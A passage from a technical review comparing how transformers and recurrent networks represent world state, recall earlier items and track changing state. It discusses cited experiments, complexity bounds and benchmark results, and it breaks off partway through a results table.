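Averaging produces the coordinates x_t/t and y_t/t. A recurrent network does not need to divide by t, because it can add each move to a running position. Brenner and colleagues did not try plain x_t and y_t as coordinates, so their encoding fits could penalise a recurrent network for storing the same information in a different form.

Even a network whose activations were exactly x_t and y_t would incur this penalty. If every combination of position and time in the first eight steps counts once, the coordinates x_t/t, y_t/t and log t account for 0.90 of the variance in its activations. That is lower than the best transformer scores, even though the network tracks position perfectly, but higher than all the recurrent scores. If the combinations were instead weighted by how often they occur, the score on Walker L would fall to about 0.64. Brenner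 and colleagues fit one averaged activation vector per combination, so 0.90 is probably the better guide. If so, the choice of coordinates could explain part of the gap but not all of it.

Averaging over paths also changes how to interpret the gap, because the averaged activations can depend only on position and time. If the encoding fit is still below 1, it must be because the activations are not a linear function of the three coordinates, rather than because the network stores unrelated information. The domes and bowls suggest the same thing, since a linear map fits a curved surface badly even when position and time determine every point on it.

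The result therefore shows that transformers represent the state more linearly, in coordinates that suit attention. This is narrower than the claim that they separate the state from everything else. To test the broader claim, one would measure how much the activations differ between paths that reach the same position at the same time. In a network that discards the path, they would differ very little.

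The comparison also depends on where the fit is measured. A transformer can be measured at several stages, and the high scores come from the stage where the coordinates are clearest. After the MLP block, the reported fit drops to between 0.64 and 0.86 on Walkers L and D, and to between 0.08 and 0.75 on Walker O. The description of these later fits is unclear about the direction of the regression, so the numbers may not be strictly comparable, but if they are, they overlap with the recurrent range. The later stage is arguably the fairer match for a recurrent network's top hidden state, because that state has to supply the output layer as well as store information about the past.

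The LSTM measurements also have a gap, because Brenner and colleagues examined only the hidden state, which is a squashed and gated copy of the cell. *Compact but Moving* (2026) treats the hidden state and the cell, 192 numbers each, as the complete state of its LSTM. If the LSTM keeps a running position, the cell is more likely than the hidden state to hold it in a straight form. This gap cannot explain the results for GRUs, though, because a GRU has no separate cell and its hidden states form much the same shapes.

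Two other limitations matter less. The transformer scores come from the data used to fit the regression, while the recurrent scores come from held-out data. This favours the transformers, but probably only slightly, because the regression has just three coordinates and a few hundred combinations of position and time to fit. Brenner and colleagues also trained only one network per configuration, so nobody knows how much the scores vary between random seeds. The close agreement among 20 recurrent designs makes it unlikely that a few unlucky runs produced the whole difference.

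### Where attention gives only a rough belief

The grid walk suits attention unusually well, because the position is a sum of moves and a sum is easy to get from an average. A belief about a hidden Markov model is harder, and on Mess3 attention only adds up a separate correction for each letter. Piotrowski and colleagues call the result a constrained belief update. With x again as the chance of moving to each of the other states, the constrained belief after d letters is

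π + Σₛ (1 − 3x)^(d−s) (b(zₛ) − π)

Here π is the belief before seeing any letters, which gives each state a probability of 1/3, and b(zₛ) is the belief after seeing only the letter at position s. The sum runs over all positions up to d.

Suppose x is 0.15, each letter matches the state 60% of the time, and the letters are A and then B. The A alone gives a belief of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and its correction shrinks by a factor of 0.55 by the time of the B. Adding the two corrections to π gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), while the exact belief is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The sum puts the states in the right order but makes the third state too unlikely, because the amount it subtracts for each letter doesn't depend on how much probability the other letter has already removed.

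This account predicts that the attention a position receives will shrink by the same factor, 1 − 3x, with each further step, whatever the letters are. It also predicts that the vectors attention adds to the residual stream will point towards the three corners of the belief triangle, one for each letter. Piotrowski and colleagues found both patterns in their trained one-layer models. The main exception was the codes for the first two positions, which lay along the predicted line but pointed the opposite way. The predicted geometry was most accurate when a letter matched its state between 20% and 60% of the time, and became gradually less accurate outside that range.

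Attention on the grid works the same way, except that its weights are equal. A move to the right still counts in full seven steps later, whereas evidence about a state that keeps changing goes out of date. In both tasks, the weights depend mainly on a symbol's position in the sequence, and the symbol itself determines only what gets added.

However, the clean representation appears at a different stage in each task. On the grid, the coordinates are clearest just after attention and fade after the MLP. On Mess3, attention produces only the approximate belief, and the MLP then stretches and compresses it into the exact one. The transformer would therefore look good on the grid and worse on Mess3 if both were measured just after attention. Its advantage at that stage may apply mainly to world states that are simple sums.

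*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) reports a similar division of labour in 45 transformers with about 4,000 parameters each. Each group of three symbols in the data represents a cause and its two effects, in random order. Each effect matches the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the group's alphabet. When that probability is 0.8, seeing one effect should give 80% confidence about the cause, and seeing two that agree should give 94%. An average of two agreeing codes is no stronger than one code, which is the same problem as the lost count on the grid. Attention produces a coarse belief about the cause, and the final normalisation layer adjusts this belief for the number of symbols seen, which gives approximately the right probability. When Mohammadpour and Franke changed the internal belief, the predictions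 changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

These results explain why a transformer goes through intermediate forms that a recurrent network can avoid. They do not show that the transformer ends up with a cleaner representation, because neither study trained recurrent networks. The formula for constrained updating also cannot describe how a transformer predicts the third bit in the process where every third bit depends on whether the previous two differ. In that process, a single earlier bit does not change the odds for the current state, so the formula's corrections for earlier bits are all zero.

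### Counting dimensions instead of fitting coordinates

*Transformers learn factored representations* compares transformers and recurrent networks using a method that doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates. Its data come from five small processes that run side by side, three of the Mess3 type and two Bloch Walks. Each combination of their outputs has its own symbol, for a total of 432, and nothing in the symbols indicates that there are five processes. A network could represent its belief about all five processes jointly, which takes 242 dimensions, or keep a separate two-dimensional belief for each, which takes only 10 in total. When the processes are independent, the smaller representation loses no information.

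After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's residual stream, compared with about 100 before training. The directions for different processes were also close to perpendicular. The representation stayed low-dimensional even in transformers with 480 dimensions, which were more than enough to represent the joint belief.

The plain recurrent networks and LSTMs also learned separate beliefs. Linear maps recovered all five beliefs from every network, and the variance was always closer to the 10-dimensional prediction than to the 242-dimensional one. Narrow recurrent networks matched the transformers, with 10 dimensions accounting for 95% of the variance. In wider recurrent networks, the variance spread over more dimensions, starting at smaller widths in LSTMs than in plain recurrent networks.

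This supports the view that transformers separate world state more cleanly, and the objection about x_t/t does not apply here. However, the difference is a matter of degree and depends on width. The extra dimensions in the recurrent networks could hold traces of past symbols or come from the same beliefs lying on a curved surface, and counting dimensions cannot distinguish these explanations. The test also inherits the weakness of Mess3 and the Bloch Walk, whose next-symbol probabilities already determine the belief.

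The paper argues that transformers favour separate beliefs. When random symbols replaced some of the real ones, separate beliefs were no longer enough to predict optimally. The transformers' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded only later as the models learned the remaining dependencies. The paper calls this an inductive bias of the architecture. But recurrent networks also learn separate beliefs, so the tendency is probably not specific to attention.

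Treating low dimension as a sign of structure in general is also risky, since the dominant direction that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found in large transformer language models did not seem to hold extra facts. In the five-process experiment, the researchers know what the beliefs are, so they can confirm that the few dimensions contain them. They cannot check this with natural text.

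## The view that recurrent networks lack needed operations

On the grid walks, transformers and recurrent networks both track the walker's position and differ only in how simply they represent it. Some researchers make the stronger claim that certain kinds of inference need operations that recurrent networks lack. The usual example is looking up an earlier item by its content. An attention block can do this directly, while a recurrent network has to answer from a state of fixed size.

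Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, argue that LSTMs also fail to carry a belief forward when the hidden situation keeps changing. A mathematical proof supports the claim about looking things up, but only for long inputs. The evidence for the claim about changing beliefs is much weaker, since it comes from a few trained networks.

### Counting the bits

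In associative recall, a network reads a list of pairs and then a probe, and has to name the probe's partner. If the list is k 7, m 2, r 5 and the probe is m, the answer is 2.

Suppose there are N cues, and each has a target drawn at random from 256 possibilities. For any given cues, there are 256^N possible lists of targets. The network does not know in advance which cue will be the probe, so its state must be different for every list. If two lists led to the same state, the network would give the same answers for both, and at least one of those answers would be wrong. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values, so

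2^b ≥ 256^N = 2^(8N), and therefore b ≥ 8N

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025), in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)*, prove a general version of this. In their proof, one person runs a recurrent network over the list and sends the final state to a second person, who continues from the probe. If the second person could answer every possible probe, the state would have to encode the whole list, but a random list cannot be compressed below a certain size. A recurrent network therefore fails on long enough inputs if its memory grows more slowly than the input, even if it can write out intermediate steps before answering (chain of thought). A transformer of constant size can solve the task. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) also gives a lower bound on the size of the recurrent state for tasks of this kind.

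"Constant size" refers to the transformer's weights. The transformer needs no less memory than a recurrent network to recall the list, but its working memory grows automatically with the list because it keeps a key and a value for every earlier position.

A task can require this kind of memory without looking like recall. Wen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a graph is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two points. The network reads the links one at a time. In their construction, every point except the two hubs links to one of the hubs, and the last link can join any two consecutively numbered points. If those two points have different hubs, the last link connects the two halves into a tree, but if they share a hub, it closes a loop. Before the last link arrives, the network's state must therefore record whether each consecutive pair shares a hub, which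 takes n − 3 bits for a graph with n points.

The argument matters less when the world state is small. However long the sequence is, a walker's position and the time are three numbers, and a belief on Mess3 is three probabilities. In associative recall, by contrast, the pairs are random, so no summary is shorter than the full list. A transformer can store every pair and look one up without forming a more compact representation. Perfect recall is therefore good evidence that a model can access the past, but not that it has a structured world representation.

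### Three operations and three tasks

Agarwal and colleagues tested these operations in "Bayesian wind tunnels", their term for artificial tasks where researchers can calculate the ideal belief exactly. Every sequence has a new hidden rule, so a network cannot succeed by memorising. They divided Bayesian inference into three operations and tested each with its own task.

Accumulating a belief means combining evidence about something that does not change. In this task, each sequence has a hidden one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The network receives input–output pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. Inputs do not repeat, so the ideal prediction gives equal probability to every output that has not appeared. The network only needs 20 bits of memory, one per output, to store which outputs have appeared.

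Transporting a belief means updating it as the hidden state changes. The task is to track a hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. Each sequence comes from a new model and begins with a ten-token header that gives the model's transition and emission probabilities.

Retrieving means finding a stored item by its content, and the task is associative recall with 256 possible cues and 256 possible targets.

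For the first two tasks, the score is the average difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and the entropy of the ideal prediction:

error = average over positions of |H_network − H_ideal|

After 12 pairs in the mapping task, for example, eight outputs remain, so the ideal entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A network that predicts with 2.9 bits of entropy has an error of 0.1 bits at that position. A high error shows that a prediction is wrong, but a low error does not guarantee that it is right, because different predictions can have the same entropy. Agarwal and colleagues also compared the transformer's full predictions with the ideal ones and found close agreement.

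| Network | Accumulating: error in bits | Transporting: error in bits | Retrieving: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

The MLP is a plain feed-forward network that receives all the earlier symbols at once.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that transformers can perform all three operations, that Mamba can accumulate and transport but struggles to retrieve, and that LSTMs can only accumulate. They call this a "structural theorem", but they support it with experiments rather than a proof. Elsewhere they more carefully describe the results as what each architecture achieved under standard training.

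Mamba is a recurrent network with a fixed-size state. It had half the transformer's error on the hidden Markov models and nearly matched it at recall, although it trained for 30 epochs and the transformer needed only 12. The results therefore suggest at most that LSTMs lack a needed operation, not that all recurrent networks do.

### Why the LSTM failed at recall

The bit limit cannot explain the LSTM's recall score. Sixteen pairs require at least 128 bits, and a plain list of all the cues and targets takes 256. The LSTM was 128 units wide, so even a single layer could store this list with two bits per memory cell. Computers usually use 16 or 32 bits for each number. The paper gives the number of pairs as 16 in one place and 64 in another. The sequence length of 137 tokens fits 64 better, because 64 pairs fill 128 tokens. With 64 pairs, the list would still take only eight bits per cell.

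The LSTM's score of 0.5% also looks like a failure of training, since guessing at random among 256 targets gives 0.4%. A network that was short of memory should still remember some pairs. Remembering only the last pair, or always naming some target from the list, would give an accuracy of about 6% with 16 pairs and 1.6% with 64, so the LSTM had not learned even these crude strategies.

LSTMs can in principle look things up by content when there are not too many possible cues. One could build an LSTM by hand with one memory cell for each cue. When a pair arrives, the input gate opens only for that cue's cell, which stores a number that stands for the target. When the probe arrives, the output gate opens only for the probe's cell. With 256 cues, this takes slightly more than 256 cells, and the LSTMs in the other two tasks had 256 per layer. The number of cells needed depends on the size of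 the vocabulary rather than the length of the list. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) finds that Mamba's state also has to grow with the vocabulary.

LSTMs can also learn recall, at least on a smaller scale. In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) trained 13 architectures on associative recall with vocabularies of 20, 30 and 40 symbols. For each architecture and vocabulary, they used three learning rates, three depths and three random seeds, and they also trained larger versions of the smaller networks. The table gives the accuracy after 31 examples. The probe is sometimes a symbol that has not appeared before, so even a model with perfect memory cannot score 1 on the larger vocabularies.

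| Network | 20 symbols: best run | 20 symbols: average | 40 symbols: best run | 40 symbols: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| GRU | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2-style transformer | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The best LSTM comes close to the transformer, so LSTMs can evidently perform the operation. But they seldom learn it, and the average LSTM is far behind. Agarwal and colleagues trained LSTMs with only one set of hyperparameters, and an experiment like that could easily miss the runs in which they do learn it.

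On 20 symbols, the best LSTM also kept an accuracy of 0.99 with more than 1,000 examples, over 30 times as many as in training, while the GPT-2-style transformer fell to 0.09. The transformer failed mostly because it has no trained codes for positions beyond those in training. Transformers without position codes did well on long lists.

Recall with a single probe is also an easy test by current standards. *Zoology* (2023) notes that several models without attention already solved it at most lengths, and proposes a harder version in which the network must answer many probes at different points in the sequence. This is closer to real text, where a name such as "Tim Rice" may come up again at any time. *xLSTM* (2024) tested plain LSTMs on this version with a vocabulary of 8,192, and found that using exponential functions in the gates improved recall.

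*Naju* (2026) reports that a version of xLSTM that stores a matrix instead of a vector reached 99% on multi-probe recall at widths of 256 and 512. Naju itself, a state-space model, lost accuracy at large widths in its default form. A change that left the architecture and recurrent equations alone improved this, so the problem was mainly optimisation rather than the capacity of the state. A low recall score can therefore result from optimisation problems even in a modern recurrent network.

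### Whether LSTMs can carry a belief forward

LSTMs can probably transport beliefs, because the exact method for doing so, the forward algorithm, is a recurrence. It is the same belief update as on Mess3 and needs only the old belief, the latest symbol and two tables of probabilities, T for the transitions and E for the symbols. A recurrent network likewise computes its new state from its old state and the latest symbol.

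When the process is fixed, T and E are constants that training can build into the weights. The network only has to learn one update rule for each symbol. Riechers and colleagues found that LSTMs trained on fixed processes encode the beliefs.

The wind tunnel is a harder task because T and E are new in every sequence. With five states and five symbols, each table has five rows of five probabilities, and each row adds up to 1, so the two tables contain 40 independent numbers. The network has to read these from the header, remember them, and multiply them at every step by the belief, which it also holds only in memory. A large enough network can approximate this, but multiplying two remembered quantities is harder to learn than multiplying the belief by constants, as the network does for a fixed process.

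Memory is not the obstacle here either, because the belief adds four independent numbers to the 40 in the tables, and each of the LSTM's layers had 256 memory cells. Agarwal and colleagues showed that this LSTM did not learn to run a filter whose rules were in the prompt. They never tested a fixed process, so their result does not show that LSTMs cannot transport beliefs.

The LSTM may have learned very little of the task. Its error of 0.411 bits was about the same as that of the MLP, which has no running state. When Agarwal and colleagues examined the LSTM's final layer, a single direction accounted for 92% of the variance, and a linear probe for the entropy of the ideal belief had an R² of 0.004. For Mamba, these figures were 22% and 0.40, and its activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state.

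They attribute the difference to the LSTM's "fixed gating", but an LSTM's gates depend on the current symbol, as the comparable quantities in Mamba do. If input-dependent gating is enough for Mamba, it should be enough for the LSTM too. One would also expect a deep network that failed to train to have a final layer that varies in only one direction.

One reason to suspect this is that the LSTM had nine layers, which is a lot for an LSTM. Residual connections help signals pass through many layers, but Agarwal and colleagues describe them for the transformers and the MLPs and not for the LSTMs. They also trained all the architectures with the same settings on each task, and they do not report a separate search for settings that suit LSTMs. On the hidden Markov models, the learning rate rose to 0.0003 over 1,000 steps and then declined over the rest of the 100,000. The LSTM's error varied by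 only 0.003 bits across five random seeds, but all five runs used the same settings.

Such choices made a large difference to their own transformers. The transformer in the table above had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov models. Another of almost the same size, which they had optimised for the task, had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times lower.

Transformers can also fail when they have to apply a rule from the prompt. A follow-up by Dalal, Misra and Parekh, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), tested whether transformers could tell an arbitrary mapping from a rotation, which shifts every symbol by the same amount around a circle of 16. The transformers did well when the symbols were ordinary numbers, with an error of 0.12 bits. The error was 1.28 bits when the symbols had new random labels in every sequence and a header gave their order. Transformers up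 to 112 times larger also failed.

A transformer learned the task with an error of 0.009 bits when all sequences shared one random labelling, and a transformer trained only to read the header reached 100% accuracy. When a transformer had to both read the header and do the arithmetic, its accuracy was only 18.6%. This looks a lot like the LSTM's difficulty with new hidden Markov models. By the reasoning that Agarwal and colleagues apply to LSTMs, transformers would lack an operation as well.

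*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) compares more directly how the two families combine evidence over time. The researchers trained one-layer transformers and one-layer Mamba-2 models to estimate a hidden quantity from noisy observations. The ideal method weights all observations equally in one task, while in the other it gives older observations exponentially less weight.

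In experiments by Arda and colleagues, the transformer tended to learn equal weights and Mamba-2 tended to learn shrinking ones, regardless of which the task required. When equal weights were ideal, Mamba-2's total loss above the optimum was 1.9 times the transformer's. When shrinking weights were ideal, the transformer's total loss above the optimum was 4.3 times Mamba-2's. Both gaps largely closed when the researchers initialised each model to favour the other pattern. Neither family lacked the operation, but each learned a different version of it more easily. The study does not include LSTMs.

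### In-context learning in recurrent networks

The dispute about LSTMs and recall is part of an older dispute about in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Researchers first noticed this ability in large language models around the time transformers replaced recurrent networks, so it was unclear whether the architecture was responsible.

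*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested this with images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight images with labels, followed by an image to classify. During training, a character always had the same label, so a network could memorise it. In most sequences, the character to classify also appeared three times among the examples, so the network could instead copy its label from the prompt. To test for in-context learning, Chan and colleagues used new characters and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so that only the prompt contained the answer.

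The transformers learned to do this, but the plain recurrent networks and LSTMs never did better than chance. Chan and colleagues had matched them to the transformers in depth and width, and roughly in number of parameters. They trained each architecture 15 times at each of two depths, with different learning rates and warm-up periods. The transformers also did at least as well on the characters from training, so the recurrent networks were not better at memorising.

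At the time, this was strong evidence that in-context learning needs attention. But the memory argument cannot explain the result, because the test sequences contained only two kinds of character and two labels. The recurrent networks also had 2 or 12 layers and a width of only 64 to match the transformers, a shape that suits a transformer but not necessarily an LSTM.

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with more architectures and 1,512 training runs. When at least 90% of the training sequences repeated the character to classify, the best plain recurrent network, LSTM and GRU all learned in context. The best GRU did so even at 50%. On average, however, recurrent networks still failed, and Lee and colleagues attributed the successes to lucky hyperparameter choices. In the successful runs, the ability appeared only after about 30,000 training steps, while most of the stronger architectures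 needed fewer than 10,000.

The original result was therefore right about what usually happens but wrong about what recurrent networks can learn. Architecture strongly affects how easily a network learns an in-context method during training. Modern recurrent designs do much better at this than LSTMs. Mamba and RWKV consistently learned in context when 90% of the sequences repeated the character, as did the GPT-2-style transformer.

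Lee and colleagues found a similar order when they trained 33-million-parameter models on simple children's stories. They measured how much better each model predicted words late in the text than words near the beginning. The difference was largest for the transformers and Mamba.

### What closes the retrieval gap

Better training does not remove the difficulty with long lists, but one can calculate how wide a network must be to overcome it. Arda and colleagues study a task in which a key determines which earlier input matters for the next prediction. With R possible keys, softmax attention needs a width that grows only with the logarithm of R, while a state-space model needs a total width of at least about R / log R. Unlike the bit-counting argument, their proof places no limit on the precision of the numbers. It covers models whose gates depend on the input only in the first layer, so it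 does not apply to every recurrent network.

Their experiments fit this pattern. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the width a two-layer transformer needed for a good score stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly.

They also prove that attention without softmax fails at any fixed depth, even though it still has every earlier input available. So besides keeping all the items, the network needs a way to select one sharply, which softmax provides by giving nearly all the weight to the best match.

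Wen and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network can solve associative recall at any length if a single transformer layer is added at the end. With chain of thought, the combined network can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A recurrent network that can search its own input can do the same if it can match regular expressions, a standard way to describe text patterns, but not if it can only look up the symbol that follows a given symbol. These results are about what some choice of weights can compute, and training may not find those weights.

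A different remedy is to let the recurrent network's memory grow. *Memory Caching* (2026) gives several recurrent models a growing memory and finds that they do better at multi-probe recall than the originals.

Wen and colleagues also tested their theory by training small Mamba models and transformers on the tree problem. Neither could solve it without chain of thought. With chain of thought, Mamba's accuracy dropped quickly as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 points, and the transformers did better throughout. When the models could search the input, all of them were almost perfect, and a Mamba model with one added transformer layer performed about as well as a transformer.

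Wen and colleagues then tested larger language models on questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The models were a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, a Mamba version trained to imitate it, and a hybrid with four attention layers. They selected 350 questions that all three models could answer from the two relevant paragraphs alone, then mixed in up to six other paragraphs. Accuracy fell for every model, most for Mamba, and the hybrid did much better than Mamba. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, all three models stayed accurate however much text came before, so the difficulty was in finding the paragraphs rather than in the length of the input.

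## The view that recurrent networks track changing state better

On this view, recurrent networks should be better than transformers at state tracking, which means working out the current world state from a series of changes to it. A recurrent network suits this task because it updates its state once per symbol. A transformer has to combine all the changes in a fixed number of layers, however long the series is. Attention makes it easy to look up an item that has stayed the same since it appeared, but it helps less when every symbol changes the situation and the result depends on the exact order of the changes.

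Theory supports this view for long sequences and for networks such as LSTMs, but not for every recurrent design. Most experiments also support it. The main exception is in the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, where an LSTM failed to track hidden Markov models.

### From three objects to five

In the standard test, a network tracks a few objects as they change places. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC. Each symbol in the input is either S, which swaps the first two objects, or R, which moves the first object to the end. After each symbol, the network has to report the objects' current order. The sequence of symbols matters, since S then R gives ACB, while R then S gives CBA.

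A recurrent network can store the current order, which is one of six, and update it with each symbol. Another method skips the intermediate orders. It counts each R as +1 if an even number of swaps came before it and as −1 if an odd number did, because a swap reverses the effect of later rotations. The total is the number of times to rotate ABC. If the sequence contains an odd number of swaps, the method then swaps the first two objects.

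| Symbol | Order after it | Swaps before it | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | BAC | 0 | – |
| R | ACB | 1 | −1 |
| R | CBA | 1 | −1 |
| S | BCA | 1 | – |
| R | CAB | 2 | +1 |

The rotations add up to −1. Three rotations restore the original order, so −1 is the same as two rotations, which turn ABC into CAB. The number of swaps is even, so CAB is the final order, as in the table. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes a reduction of this kind. A transformer can do this in a few layers. At each position, one attention layer counts the earlier swaps, an MLP determines whether the count is odd, and another attention layer adds up the signed rotations.

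The method works because the effects of order disappear after a few stages. If order did not matter, making one change, then another, then undoing the first and then the second would restore the original arrangement. With three objects, any difference that remains is a rotation, and rotations give the same result in any order. Counting can therefore handle the swaps and then the rotations. Four objects need one more stage.

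Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, 60 of which use an even number of swaps. Doing two of those 60 and then undoing them in the same order can produce any of the 60, so repeating this step never removes the effects of order, and there is no simpler part to count. Mathematicians call the group of 60 A5 and the full group of 120 S5. Both are non-solvable, meaning that no series of counting stages can reproduce them.

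Tracking rearrangements of five objects is also a general test, because Barrington proved in 1986 that one can translate any system with finitely many states into such rearrangements. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that following a chess game is just as hard as tracking five objects if the notation gives only the start and target squares of each move. The proof uses sequences of moves that shuffle five pieces. Standard notation, which also names the piece, may make the task easier.

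### A fixed number of layers

A recurrent network that reads 1,000 symbols makes 1,000 updates in a row. A transformer with 12 layers has only 12 rounds of computation, but it can combine neighbouring changes without first computing the state they apply to. The first layer merges changes into pairs, the next merges pairs into groups of four, and so on. After L layers, each position covers the last 2^L changes, so 10 layers are enough for 1,000 symbols.

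Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can track any system with finitely many states if its depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. They also proved that a fixed depth is enough for every solvable system, although one part of their construction gets wider as sequences get longer.

Whether a fixed depth is enough to track five objects depends on an open problem about circuits. TC0 contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Their gates can check whether at least k inputs are on, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length. NC1 circuits use simpler gates with two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, but whether the reverse is true is unknown. Tracking three objects is in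 TC0, and tracking five is among the hardest problems in NC1.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers of fixed depth can only solve problems in TC0, as long as the number of bits in each activation grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 and NC1 are different, no such transformer can track five objects at every length. Most complexity theorists expect them to be different, but nobody has proved it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still treats the difference as an assumption.

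This assumption isn't needed to show that recurrent networks can track five objects, or that transformers can if their depth grows with the input length. It is also unnecessary under a stricter limit on precision, where each activation has the same number of bits at every length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reviews theorems showing that a standard transformer with this limit cannot track five objects. Depending on how the arithmetic rounds, such a transformer may be able to track only variables that never change once set.

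All these limits concern sequences of unbounded length. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and reads at most 1,024 symbols, and 10 layers would be enough to combine that many symbols if each layer merged neighboring pairs. The depth argument therefore does not imply that a reasonably deep transformer must fail on short sequences.

### Why some recurrent networks share the limit

One might expect every recurrent network to avoid the limit, but state-space models give up part of their power so that they can train in parallel. Their update is

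hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where Aₜ and Bₜ are matrices. In S4, an early state-space model, A is the same at every step, so applying it many times amounts to taking a power of one matrix. In Mamba, Aₜ depends on the input but is diagonal. It rescales each entry of the state separately and cannot move the content of one entry into another. Merrill and colleagues prove that a fixed number of parallel steps can compute both kinds of update, which puts these models in TC0 with the transformers.

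In the experiments in "The Illusion of State in State-Space Models", S4, Mamba's recurrent layer and transformers all failed to learn to combine permutations with a fixed number of layers. A simple recurrent network learned it with one layer, as did a state-space model with a full matrix that depends on the input. Such a matrix lets each symbol apply its own rearrangement to the state.

Gated DeltaNet, a newer linear recurrent network, keeps its state in a matrix and gets a similar ability more cheaply. At each step it multiplies the state by I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number, both computed from the input. (It also multiplies by a forgetting factor and adds new content.) Suppose the state has two rows and k is (1, −1)/√2. The multiplier for two values of β is then

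β = 1: [½ ½; ½ ½]
β = 2: [0 1; 1 0]

With β = 1, both rows become the average of the two, which erases the difference between them. With β = 2, the rows swap places. A series of swaps can produce any rearrangement, so it matters a lot whether β can reach 2. The multiplier has the eigenvalue 1 − β, which is negative only when β is greater than 1. Researchers have proved that Gated DeltaNet can track any system with finitely many states if β can go up to 2.

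### The shortcuts that transformers learn

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence length. To see whether training finds such solutions, they trained GPT-2-style transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 systems, using sequences of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on every system with finitely many states, including A5 and S5. Systems in which order matters needed more layers, and training was often unstable.

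The shortcuts were less reliable when the test sequences differed from the training data. One of the 19 systems is a single light switch that each symbol either flips or leaves alone. A transformer can count the flips and use an MLP to determine whether the total is odd, but the MLP has to learn the answer for each total. If each symbol in a sequence of 100 is equally likely to flip the switch or leave it alone, the total is above 65 only about once in a thousand sequences, so the MLP gets almost no training on such totals. The transformers in the study got worse as flips became more or less common than in training. An LSTM, which can simply store whether the switch is on, remained perfectly accurate.

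The LSTM was also perfectly accurate on sequences longer than those in training, while the transformers' accuracy fell sharply. Shifting the position codes at random during training helped but did not solve the problem, so unfamiliar position codes were only part of the cause. The transformers matched the LSTM when Liu and colleagues trained them to write out each intermediate state and to favour recent symbols.

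Li and colleagues looked inside transformers that had learned to track three or five objects. They mostly fine-tuned the language model Pythia-160M on sequences of 100 rearrangements. They then copied activations between runs on slightly different sequences to find which positions still mattered at each layer.

The results fitted two methods. In some models, each layer seemed to double the number of changes combined at a position, as in the pairing method above. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, then found the rest of the answer by similar pairing. Which method a model learned could depend on the order of the training data alone. Li and colleagues found no sign that the models went through the states one at a time or used the fixed-depth method for three objects.

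In the pairing method, the middle layers represent the combined effect of a stretch of changes, not the world state at any moment. As expected, a linear probe could read the current order from early layers only at the first few positions, and needed later layers for the rest. A recurrent network doesn't have room to store a separate summary of each stretch, so it has to carry something equivalent to the current state.

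Both kinds of transformer were accurate up to about the training length, then their accuracy dropped steeply. Those that worked out odd or even first usually failed sooner, but they could often still tell odd from even after losing track of the exact order. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, enough for pairing to cover 4,096 changes, so the drop probably reflects what the models learned from sequences of 100 changes rather than the limit on depth.

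Transformers can also prefer a shortcut when the direct rule is simple and well within their reach. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers on number sequences in which each number is a fixed combination of earlier ones, with the results wrapped around at 127. If each number is the sum of the previous three, subtracting one instance of the rule from the next gives

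qₜ = 2qₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₄

This version needs only two earlier numbers, but one of them is further back, so it cannot produce the first prediction. The transformers readily learned two-number versions like this one but had trouble with the original rule. Making the first prediction count 40 times as much in training suppressed the shortcut. The study included no recurrent networks, so it does not show whether they would also learn the two-number versions more readily.

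### Training on short sequences and testing on long ones

The broadest recent comparison comes from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, which introduces a benchmark called StateBench. Each problem gives several variables starting values and then updates them. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000 updates. Each model learned one kind of update at a time.

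| Kind of update | Example | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | Fail on longer sequences | Works at all lengths | Works at all lengths |
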